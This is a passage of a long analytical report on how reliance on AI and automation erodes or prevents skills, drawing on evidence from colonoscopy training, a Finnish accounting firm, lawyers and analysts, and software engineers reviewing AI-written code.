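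For polyp detection, the obvious measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR). *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites international guidelines that set a minimum ADR of 25%, and evidence that patients are significantly less likely to develop cancer between colonoscopies if their doctor's ADR is 35% or higher. The table gives the chance that a trainee would meet a required ADR of 25%, calculated from the binomial distribution.

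| Trainee's true ADR | Chance of passing after 100 unaided colonoscopies | Chance of passing after 500 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 13% | Under 1% |
| 25% | 54% | 52% |
| 30% | 89% | 99% |

A gate based on 100 colonoscopies would let through about one in eight trainees whose true rate was 20%. If these trainees could try again after each additional 100, about half would pass within five attempts without improving. A gate based on 500 would be much more reliable, but trainees would do most of their training without AI.

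Supervision is another problem, because a supervisor who points out a polyp raises the trainee's score. The programme would have to count only the polyps the trainee noticed first, or use recorded clips with known answers.

Someone also has to grant the trainee access to AI. The supervisor knows the trainee's work best, but a department that wants a high detection rate has a reason to switch the AI on early. An outside examiner who marks a recorded test has no such incentive. Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool or Teammate?*, argue that accountability, not capability, should govern how AI enters medical training. On that view, the trainee has to be able to answer for the decision, however well the software performs.

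If unaided skill can fade, a programme may want to retest people. It would be better to have those who fail practise on recorded cases, and leave the AI on for their patients, than to withdraw it. Withdrawal would take the AI away from the weakest doctors, whose patients probably need it most.

Verdonk (2026), writing in *JMIR Medical Education*, proposes combining exercises in which trainees lose access to AI with defined thresholds of unaided proficiency. This is close to requiring trainees to prove themselves unaided before they get AI.

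### What European endoscopists agreed

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy sets out its official position on training with AI in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, published online in December 2025 and in print in 2026). The society's experts approved all six of its statements in an anonymous vote. The first, with 93% agreement, is that clinicians who use AI in endoscopy need "basic competency in standard endoscopic procedures".

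That sounds like a requirement that trainees prove themselves unaided before using AI, but the document makes no recommendation on whether they should start with AI or learn the basics first. Mori and colleagues say the evidence is too limited. The two positions are consistent if the first applies to doctors using AI in their own practice and the second to supervised learners, although the document doesn't make this distinction.

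The first statement gives no test or threshold, so a hospital couldn't use it to decide when a trainee may use AI. The society also admits that it has no direct evidence for the requirement. It infers from other studies that doctors need to handle the instrument and interpret images well enough to benefit from the AI without being misled by it. That reasoning concerns using AI well and doesn't address protecting the ability to work without it.

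Another statement, with 92% agreement, is that hospitals should monitor measures such as ADR before, during and after introducing AI. Mori and colleagues add that a hospital could withdraw the software if it had unwanted effects, and might need a period without it to see how doctors perform alone. These safeguards are for a whole department, but a programme could apply the same measurements to individual trainees.

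None of the six statements calls for AI-off sessions, although two of the co-authors have called for them elsewhere. Omer Ahmad recommended regular practice without AI in his comment on the Polish study, and Uri Kopylov, who led the group responsible for the first three statements, co-wrote the letter proposing AI-off sessions for fellows. The omission may be due to timing, since the experts voted in February 2025, six months before the Polish study appeared, and the rules did not allow substantive changes afterwards.

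Lei, Marlicz and colleagues welcome the curriculum in a published reply, *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training* (2026), but oppose withholding AI from trainees. They would rather define the skills needed to work with AI, such as responding to an uncertain prediction, and use simulators to stage disagreements between the trainee and the software. They accept that introducing AI too early could cause dependency, mental overload and automation bias, but they think early use could also reinforce careful inspection. They want trials to establish when AI supports learning and when AI replaces it.

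Their main analogy is the scope guide, a display of the colonoscope's position inside the patient. Trainees learn to combine the display with what they see and feel, and can adapt when it is missing. The analogy only partly fits, because the display gives trainees information for steering but leaves the steering to them, while CADe points to the polyps they are supposed to be learning to find.

### The case for waiting

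Simar Bajaj, a Stanford medical student and journalist, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, argued against early reliance on AI in *The Guardian* in August 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), summarises their argument. They write that a doctor who forgets how to reason may recover the ability, but one who never learned may not. Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses, leave some out, and learn from the omissions and sometimes from the embarrassment. Now they can get a nearly perfect list from OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians.

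BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) uses chest pain as an example of what trainees would miss. In a study of 42.6 million US emergency visits for chest pain, doctors eventually diagnosed acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, in only 5.1%. More than half of the patients had a cause unrelated to the heart. Doctors therefore have to consider many possibilities from the start, and trainees don't practise this if AI always writes the first list of possible diagnoses.

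Bajaj and Sakran propose that trainees regularly handle cases without AI, and they compare this to the FAA's advice that pilots periodically fly by hand. That advice is for qualified pilots, so it supports regular unaided practice more than it supports requiring trainees to prove themselves before they get AI.

Regular AI-free cases would also be easier to enforce than withholding AI until trainees prove themselves. A hospital can restrict its polyp-detection software to approved users, but it can't stop a trainee from opening a chatbot on a phone. 凤凰网 reports that about two-thirds of US doctors already use OpenEvidence. For chatbots, a programme can realistically only watch trainees work through some cases without AI.

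In October 2026, Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter made a similar argument in *JAMA*. According to a Greek report, Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), they warn that trainees who depend on algorithms too early may never develop independent clinical skills. They recommend training both with and without AI, and teaching trainees to check its suggestions. Here too, trainees would not have to pass a test before using AI.

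The best evidence that AI can harm learners comes from schools rather than hospitals. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Students with an ordinary version of the chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that none of them could use it for. Liu and colleagues gave adults fraction problems and found a smaller loss after only a few minutes with AI.

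These results may not apply to medicine in the same way. A resident has years of training and a supervisor who asks hard questions. But residents are busier than schoolchildren, which gives them more reason to take the AI's answer and move on.

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a perspective on never-skilling, led by a team at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* summarises the perspective as a risk model and research agenda, and notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking.

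There is better evidence that inexperienced doctors are easier to mislead. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists much more than that of very experienced ones. This supports waiting to give trainees AI until they have some judgement of their own, even if AI doesn't slow their learning. In a Straits Times essay, *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), Rachael Bedard, a doctor who teaches residents, writes that she is confident in her own mastery and uses AI all the time, but worries about what it means for people who are still learning.

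The physician Grover shares Levartovsky and Kopylov's worry that colonoscopy trainees who always have detection software may never develop a good search pattern. He adds that these trainees may judge whether they have looked carefully enough by the software's cues. He concedes that there are no definitive data on how trainees who start with AI differ from those who don't.

### The case for early access

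AI helps trainees find more adenomas while they are using it. The clearest test is ENDOAID-TRAIN, a randomised trial in Hong Kong that Lau, Ho and colleagues describe in *Effect of real-time computer-aided polyp detection system (ENDOAID) on adenoma detection*. With the software, 22 trainees who had each done fewer than 500 previous procedures found adenomas in 57.5% of patients, compared with 44.5% without it. The trial doesn't show what the trainees could do alone after learning with AI.

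The table compares this trial with four other studies. The figures in the first four rows come from a review by Ho, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, and those in the last row come from Orzeszko and colleagues. The *adenoma miss rate* is the share of adenomas that the first examination missed and a second one found, so a lower rate is better.

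| Study | Learners | Measure | AI group | Comparison group | Was the AI on when researchers measured the AI group? |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hong Kong | 22 trainees | ADR | 57.5% | 44.5% | Yes |
| Europe and US | 10 non-experts | ADR | 53.3% | 44.5% | Yes |
| Japan | 6 trainees | Miss rate | 25.6% | 38.6% | Yes |
| China | 8 novices | Miss rate | 18.8% | 43.7% | Yes |
| Kraków, Poland | 6 newly trained doctors | ADR | 35.5% | 30.3% | No |

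*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis published in October 2026, pools trials that compare colonoscopy with and without AI, so it also can't show what trainees retain when the software is off.

The trials do show how requiring trainees to work unaided first would harm patients. If a trainee had to do 500 colonoscopies before getting software that would have raised detection by 13 percentage points, about 65 patients would have no adenoma found when the software would have led to at least one being found. A supervisor would catch some of the missed adenomas. Beginners also gained the most in Hong Kong, which suggests that the requirement would withhold AI when it helps most. Ho and colleagues report a relative increase in adenoma detection rate of 58% for trainees with fewer than 200 procedures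 and 36% for those with 200 to 500. These figures seem to be adjusted, because the review gives an overall increase of 41% where the raw rates imply 29%.

The Chinese trial also casts doubt on the European society's view that doctors need basic competence to benefit from AI. Its novices had no previous training in colonoscopy, yet with AI they missed 19% of adenomas, compared with 27% for experts without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the novices clearly did much better with AI than without it.

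But AI doesn't always make up for inexperience. Ho and colleagues describe a Japanese study of capsule endoscopy, in which patients swallow a tiny camera and doctors later watch the video. With AI, four trainees found 55% of erosions and ulcers, not significantly more than the 47% they found without it. Two experts working alone found 84%. The AI cut the trainees' average reading time from 21 minutes to 5, so they also spent much less time practising.

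### The cohort that tested trainees with the AI off

The Kraków study is the most useful for judging a gate because Orzeszko and colleagues measured what the doctors could do alone. Three endoscopists had trained with CADe and three without it, each doing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The team then reviewed each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. The doctors trained with CADe found adenomas in 5.3 percentage points more of their patients than the others did (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.6).

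The result is the opposite of what we would expect if AI prevented trainees from learning to search. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, and Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's frequent alerts had taught them to look more carefully. That explanation is plausible, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.

The confidence interval makes the result look much more certain than it is. It treats the 6,000 patients as independent, but only six doctors examined them, and doctors differ a lot whatever their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a range of 14% to 36% for the ADR of gastroenterology trainees. If the true rates of doctors trained in the same way had a standard deviation of 5 points, two groups of three would differ by at least 5.3 points about one time in five by chance.

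Nobody randomly assigned the six doctors to their training either, so the more careful ones may have been in the AI group. The study also left out any colonoscopies the doctors did with AI after training. The AI-trained doctors may therefore have kept using the software between the unaided examinations that were counted, in which case the study didn't test what happens when they lose it entirely.

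The results for serrated lesions are another reason for caution. The AI-trained doctors found them in 12.5% of patients and the others in 7.1%. This is a bigger relative difference than for adenomas, yet CADe did not improve detection of these lesions in the large Veterans study. The three doctors may have been more careful in general, which seems more likely than the software having taught them to recognise serrated lesions.

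In Norway, inexperienced doctors returned to about their original detection rate once the software was removed, with neither a clear lasting benefit nor a clear loss. Together with the Kraków result, this makes severe never-skilling in polyp detection less likely, but neither study is large enough to rule out a moderate effect. Both also concern software that draws boxes on a screen, whereas a chatbot that produces a whole diagnosis takes over much more of the thinking.

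If the hospital in Kraków had set a higher threshold, requiring an unaided adenoma detection rate of 35% before granting access to AI, the group trained without AI would have failed on average, while the group that had already used it would have passed.

Some people also doubt that trainees will need every skill they might have to prove unaided. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how people in the 1960s wrongly feared that calculators would ruin pupils' mathematics. It adds that the comparison may not be reassuring, because AI increasingly takes over judgement and interpretation. Schools also preserved pupils' core skills when they adapted to calculators, so the precedent supports keeping some unaided practice.

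### Help that comes after the trainee's answer

A programme can limit what the AI does instead of banning it or allowing unlimited access. Bastani and colleagues gave another group of students a chatbot that offered hints written with teachers' help instead of full answers. These students did 127% better than the control group during practice and about as well in the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the students learned no more than those without AI. Maier and colleagues' guidance-first assistant also led to no clear harm or gain.

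Monnerat draws the same distinction for medical trainees. An AI that gives the diagnosis may let them skip the mental effort, while one that asks questions and gives feedback may support their reasoning. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, gives this idea weak support. In one trial with 187 students, a personalised learning aid based on a language model improved practical skills by 0.67 standard deviations. Six trials of AI tools that assist with procedures, with 305 students in total, showed no clear effect (0.18, 95% confidence interval −0.97 to 1.34). The tools and tasks differed too much for this to be a fair comparison between AI that gives hints and AI that gives answers.

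For diagnosis, a programme could have trainees read each case unaided first, then explain to a supervisor any changes they make after seeing the AI's output. A review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* offers a structure for that conversation, DEFT-AI, which Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* expands as "diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement". The supervisor matters because trainees may abandon a correct answer when the AI disagrees, as many of the doctors and students classifying heart sounds did.

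In colonoscopy, having a supervisor in the room makes it easier to run the AI while hiding its marks from the trainee. The marks could appear only on the supervisor's screen, and the supervisor would point out any marked lesion the trainee missed. Trainees might still search less carefully, knowing someone would correct them, but supervised training already carries that risk.

This would remove the main objection to a gate, since patients wouldn't have to go without AI while trainees qualified. The programme could show trainees the boxes once they reached the threshold, and hide them again from time to time to check that the trainees could still manage alone.

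In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) prefer scheduled practice sessions "totally free from digital aids", in which trainees would accept some inefficiency and risk as part of learning. They also want exams to test whether trainees can generate an answer as well as recognise one. They acknowledge that systematic evidence on deskilling is limited, and they cite an article on an institute's website for the sessions. Inefficiency is acceptable when it helps trainees learn, but patients bear the risk, so these sessions should use simulated cases or a supervisor who can see the AI's output.

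To compare early and late access, a trial could randomly assign trainees to start with or without AI, then test everyone unaided at the end of training. If trainees' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the trial would need about 20 trainees in each group, each doing 300 unaided colonoscopies, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. That is nearly seven times as many doctors as in Kraków, but a few large training programmes could run the trial together. The trial should also test both groups with the AI on, including on lesions that it fails to mark.

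### Gates that hospitals already use

Banner Health's review of AI tools could keep a bad tool away from trainees, but it doesn't test whether trainees are ready to use the approved ones. Dyrda reports that the health system's president of academic delivery worries that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills.

Trainees in Kraków must complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies before they finish training, but this rule doesn't determine when they get AI. It also counts procedures instead of measuring skill. A programme with such a rule could add an unaided detection test at that point, when it already has to decide whether the trainee can work without a supervisor.

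## Accountants and other analysts: which skills to keep and which to let go

Most evidence on losing automation comes from medicine, but the fullest account of a workplace that lost it is about a Finnish accounting firm. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how the firm removed a program that had done one part of its accountants' work for over a decade, and the accountants found they could no longer do that part themselves. The program wasn't AI in today's sense, but it had taken over a whole piece of skilled reasoning, as newer tools can.

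### What the accountants had forgotten

The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of other companies. The program handled fixed assets, such as machines, cars and buildings, which lose value over time. Finnish companies can write off an asset at one rate in their accounts and another for tax. If a company writes €15,000 off a machine in its accounts this year but only €10,000 for tax, its accountant has to track the other €5,000 until the company can claim it. Untracked mismatches build up and become hard to trace. Accountants are legally responsible for these reports, and in extreme cases misconduct can lead to prison.

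An accountant typed each asset's details into the program and got back a finished tax report, along with answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The program could also display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed, so the accountants saw little reason to follow the changes themselves.

In 2015 managers replaced the program and the firm's main accounting system with a single general system. The accountants had asked for certain features, but they couldn't list everything they needed because they didn't know everything the old program did. The planners left out the function that allocated the differences between the two kinds of write-off, which they considered a "luxury feature". Nobody did this by hand, and it took months for anyone to notice that the balance sheets didn't match.

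To recover, the accountants copied the old program's tax form into Excel and worked backwards from past client records to reconstruct its calculations. They studied the regulations and wrote manuals together. The firm sent them on courses and paid the old program's vendor to help with the hardest cases. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the switch.

One of the accountants had never done the task by hand, so hers was a case of never-skilling.

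The evidence is weak in places. Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems, and nobody tested their skills before or after the change. The group's later paper also lists the program as in use for seven years instead of more than a decade. But clients and the tax office noticed the missing allocations, and that failure is better evidence than accountants' impressions of their own decline.

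### How reliance feeds itself

The later paper tries to explain why nobody saw the problem coming. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, went back to the firm for more interviews and described a loop:

1. The task is tedious, so accountants leave it to the program.
2. The program works well, so they stop following what it does, keeping up with the rules and checking its reports.
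3. Their skills fade, which makes the task harder to do by hand.
4. The harder it gets, the more they rely on the program.

Managers are caught in a similar loop. Because the program saves time without causing visible errors, they see no reason to insist on training, and skills fade further. The firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching everyone else. It encouraged the others to attend outside courses but didn't require it, and never assessed their skills. One accountant recalled not paying attention during the internal training because the program already handled the changes. The designated expert left soon after managers decided to drop the program, and the firm lost most of its remaining knowledge.

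The loops are a plausible reading of one firm's history, and practising accountants the researchers consulted found them relevant to their work. The loops don't predict how quickly skills fade, and the researchers say they can't pinpoint when the loss happens.

They also put much of the blame on complacency. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in The Conversation that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial but thought complacency had caught his team off guard. That explanation is debatable. The program seems to have made hardly any mistakes, so light checking may have been about right for its error rate, and the harm to the firm came from losing the program.

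A little unaided practice might have prevented most of the trouble. If two accountants had prepared one client's report by hand each year and compared it with the program's version, they would probably have discovered, while they could still look up the answers, which steps they had forgotten. No firm seems to have tested this.

### Lawyers, consultants and other analysts

Newer studies of people who lost AI help after using it for analytical work have found nothing like the Finnish firm's collapse. The longest, a randomised experiment by Autor and colleagues, tested an AI drafting assistant over three months with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms (reviewed in *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026). The assistant improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. Afterwards, the lawyers worked without AI to mark up corrections to a document. Senior lawyers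 who had used the assistant did better than those who hadn't, but juniors showed no average gain.

The raters who scored the work were blinded, according to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. Neither group seems to have got worse over the three months, which is reassuring about deskilling. But juniors had not become better at correcting a document, which is close to what a lawyer has to do with an AI's draft.

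Four professors at the University of Minnesota found a clearer benefit among law students. The trial had about 100 second- and third-year students, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. Some used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and others had AI only for the final edit. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that early use could help students even in later stages, when they no longer had it. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, explained in a comment on Leiter Reports (2026) that AI had helped the students understand the legal sources, which improved their later reasoning, a result the team hadn't expected.

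However, the students were still reasoning about the same sources. The trial shows that a good explanation remains useful after the AI is gone, but it does not show that students could read the next set of sources equally well without AI. According to TaxProf Blog, AI also tended to improve weak first drafts and weaken strong ones.

A larger experiment has the same limitation. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose from several documents, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. AI had raised the same group's scores on the main task by much more, 1.24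 standard deviations. People who relied heavily on AI did much better on the later questions only if they had also put sustained effort into the task. People chose how hard to work, so effort may not have caused the difference.

The closest example of a real outage comes from customer support, where the work is simpler. Riva and colleagues describe a study of 5,172 agents whose AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. When the system went down, the agents kept part of that gain. They had evidently learned from its suggestions, which came from a model trained on the best agents' conversations.

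Research on consultants is mostly about how well they work while using AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which, on tasks close to their daily work, even experienced consultants often failed to recognise when AI was likely to mislead them. Those who questioned or amended its suggestions did better than those who accepted them unchanged.

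The evidence on auditors is old and concerns earlier software. The 2018 accounting paper cites studies in which long-term users of computerised decision aids lost knowledge of auditing, but also one that found no deskilling from a general business system. There seems to be no study of financial analysts, intelligence analysts or forecasters who lost AI help after relying on it. The review by Riva and colleagues, whose final search was in October 2026, lists none, although it was not exhaustive.

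These results don't contradict the Finnish case, because the accountants had handed over an entire task for years, whereas the lawyers had three months with a drafting tool and the other analysts had a single exercise. A law firm whose juniors have never drafted a patent without AI would be a much closer comparison, but researchers haven't had time to study one.

### The case for letting some skills lapse

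Even if people lose a skill, they may be better off without it. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, trained when doctors still counted white blood cells by hand under a microscope. A machine does it now, and nobody asks whether doctors have become worse at counting. In Awesome Capital's *AI Eroding Cognitive Skills in Doctors* (2025), a repost of a Medscape article, Shah says the right question is how faithfully a tool can take over a doctor's task completely. He would start with drudgery and leave diagnosis for later.

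In the same article, Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University argues that some deskilling is inevitable. If AI becomes consistently better at a technical task, she says, making doctors keep doing it just to preserve their expertise could harm patients. This is a serious objection to AI-off days, because the better the tool gets, the more patients stand to lose when doctors work without it.

Nabil Chehade's story about open abdominal surgery is also about a skill that became less necessary, but Tanner quotes him as saying that medicine has to work towards such solutions. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation" and compare managing it properly to what happened with calculators and autopilot. They still want clinicians to maintain basic vigilance without AI and to trust AI appropriately when they use it.

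The main argument for keeping an old skill is that a person may need it to notice that the tool is wrong. Chiara Natali of the University of Milan-Bicocca warns in the Medscape article that tools which rank diagnoses or fill in reports may erode the ability to judge when not to follow them. The Finnish accounting manager similarly said that someone who has lost the know-how won't stop to ask "does this number really make sense".

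I find this reply convincing for some tasks and weak for others, which is presumably not what either side would like.

A doctor can see that a cell count makes no sense for a healthy patient without counting the cells. But an accountant who has never worked out a tax write-off has little to compare the program's figure with. Having the skill isn't always enough, though, as the experienced consultants showed.

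Rinta-Kahila and colleagues consider it harmless to lose an obsolete skill, but not to lose one that people need for work they are still accountable for. That rule is sensible but too broad, because professionals are accountable for almost everything they sign.

### A test for choosing skills

Riva and colleagues suggest choosing which skills to preserve by their strategic importance and the cost of losing them when the system fails. A fuller test also has to consider how often the tool is absent or wrong, how fast the skill returns, and whether anyone else retains it. As a rough formula:

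yearly value of keeping a skill = *N* × *C* × (*a* × *g* × *s* + *w* × *d*)

- *N* is the number of cases a year, and *C* is the cost of a mistake.
- *a* is the share of cases in which the tool is absent.
- *g* is how much more often a person without practice would get those cases wrong than a practised one.
- *s* is the share of those extra mistakes that remain after people relearn the skill or call in someone who has kept it.
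- *w* is the share of cases in which the tool is present but wrong.
- *d* is the extra share of the tool's mistakes that a practised person would catch.

Unaided practice is worthwhile if this value exceeds its yearly cost plus any harm to the people served during practice. Being able to relearn a skill quickly or call a skilled colleague helps when the tool is unavailable, but not when the tool makes an error that nobody notices, because nobody then knows they need help.

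Organisations rarely know *w* or *d*. In the Medscape article, Ethan Goh, who directs an AI research group at Stanford, proposes comparing AI alone with AI plus doctors on each task, then deciding which skills to keep training. That would help estimate *w*, but estimating *d* also requires comparing practised and unpractised people on cases the AI gets wrong.

For most doctors, the value of practice at counting white blood cells is close to zero. If the machine breaks down, the laboratory can use another one or have its staff count through a microscope, so *s* is tiny. Practice would rarely help a doctor spot a wrong result either, because the doctor sees a number and not the cells. Doctors can let this skill go as long as the laboratory keeps it.

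**Fixed-asset accounting.** Whether accountants should keep this skill depends on why they might need it. Suppose four accountants prepare 100 reports a year, each mistake costs €2,000, and the firm is without its program one year in ten (*a* = 0.1). In such a year, unpractised accountants would get 30 more reports in every 100 wrong than practised ones, but relearning and outside help would prevent half of those extra mistakes. When the program is available, it gets one report in 200 wrong, and practice would help accountants catch half of its errors. All these figures are invented.

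| | Yearly value of practice |
|---|---:|
| When the program is absent: 100 × €2,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 | €3,000 |
| When the program is wrong: 100 × €2,000 × 0.005 × 0.5 | €500 |

If practice costs €1,000 a year per accountant, training all four costs €4,000 and isn't quite worth it. Training two costs €2,000 and keeps most of the value, provided they can help the others when the program disappears. Relying on one trained accountant is risky, as the Finnish firm discovered when its expert left.

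If the program instead gets one report in 20 wrong, catching its errors is worth €5,000 a year, but only if every accountant who checks reports has the skill. The firm should then train all four. A newer AI tool that makes more mistakes than the old program could therefore require more people to keep practising, even if it does more of the work.

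## Software engineers who review AI-written code

At leading AI companies, models now write most of the code, and engineers tell them what to build and review the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in its stock-market listing documents that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the October filing, which Anthropic revised on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the revised filing also shows that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

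Engineers cannot carefully read all the code they are now responsible for. An engineer who added 50 lines a day in 2024 would now be responsible for 2,250 lines a day, which would take seven and a half hours to read at an assumed 300 lines an hour.

Anthropic sells coding tools, so it has a reason to advertise high figures. Wordy code also raises both figures, and writing code is only part of the job. In September the company estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the work on its next models, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

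AI's share is probably lower in most other places. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits (saved code changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub early in 2026. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that edits and runs code by itself. But that figure covers only one product, and Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with some agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

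### What engineers do less of

Experienced programmers say AI has changed how they work more than what they produce. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 programmers, 33 of them software engineers, to rate 26 activities and experiences with and without AI. They reported that with AI they searched documentation less, broke down problems less, talked less with colleagues about technical matters and made less use of a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program to find a fault. They rated writing and fixing code about the same with and without AI. The changes were larger among people with at least five years' experience.

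Engineers would need these habits when the AI gets something wrong, so the survey is a reason for concern. But it records only what people believe about themselves. In activity logs covering two years, *Evolving with AI* (2026) instead found no change in how often AI users debugged, while people who didn't use AI debugged less and less. Neither the survey nor the logs measure how well anyone debugs.

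Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart, for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026). According to a summary by Mali and colleagues, people who answered both times described a shift from creating code to verifying it. The share who thought AI had worsened their mental load, feedback or concentration rose from 14% to 27%.

### The trial with 52 engineers

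The best-known experiment on AI and programming skill comes from Anthropic's own research programme. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well engineers learned Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None of the 52 participants had used it before. The experiment had three stages:

1. Everyone did a short warm-up exercise without AI.
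2. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that keeps printing while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution.
3. Everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

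The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Lenharo, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010), but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, of about 4 to 30 percentage points.

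AI didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. But everyone with AI completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but their explanation is convincing. The median person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the median person with AI ran into one. If Shen and Tamkin are right, people who use AI get less of the experience that teaches them to debug.

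How people used the assistant seems to have mattered at least as much as whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
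| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by group size, scores averaged about 33% for the twelve people in the first three rows and about 69% for the other twelve, who did as well as people without AI. But the groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, engineers who found Trio hard may have relied on the assistant more and would have done badly anyway.

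People who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. Typing alone apparently teaches little, so unaided practice has to include working out the solution.

Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary describes the group as "mostly junior". People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the result isn't limited to beginners.

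The trial measured how much people learned about something new in about an hour, not whether they had lost existing skills. It is evidence of never-skilling on a small scale and does not show how quickly an experienced engineer's debugging might decline. Small failures to learn could still add up, because engineers often have to learn new tools. A team worried about this should withhold AI while someone is learning a tool, since a day without AI on familiar code would not help.

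### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave people less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand their own program after an agent has written it. They had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

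The agent users built better games than the chatbot users but understood them much less well, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot's help. The agent users did not do much better at this, despite starting from better code.

Seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for six who let changes through automatically. The first group had started with somewhat more knowledge, so their more careful reviewing may not explain the difference. They still scored below the chatbot users' average.

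In both groups, students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better. This modestly supports keeping coding skills, which seem to help people understand code they didn't write. Most students preferred the agent, even though its users rated their own understanding lower.

### Have experienced engineers lost skills?

Nobody seems to have tested how well experienced engineers debug or review code unaided before and after a year or more of working with AI. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) says at least three empirical studies support concerns about skill atrophy, two of them from AI companies. It cites Anthropic's warning about junior engineers and a study of 1,032 university students, but neither shows that experienced engineers have lost a skill.

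METR found that many engineers no longer want to work without AI. It recruited 57 open-source developers, with a median of 10 years' experience, to compare how long their tasks took with and without AI. The developers proposed their own tasks, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not proposed some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

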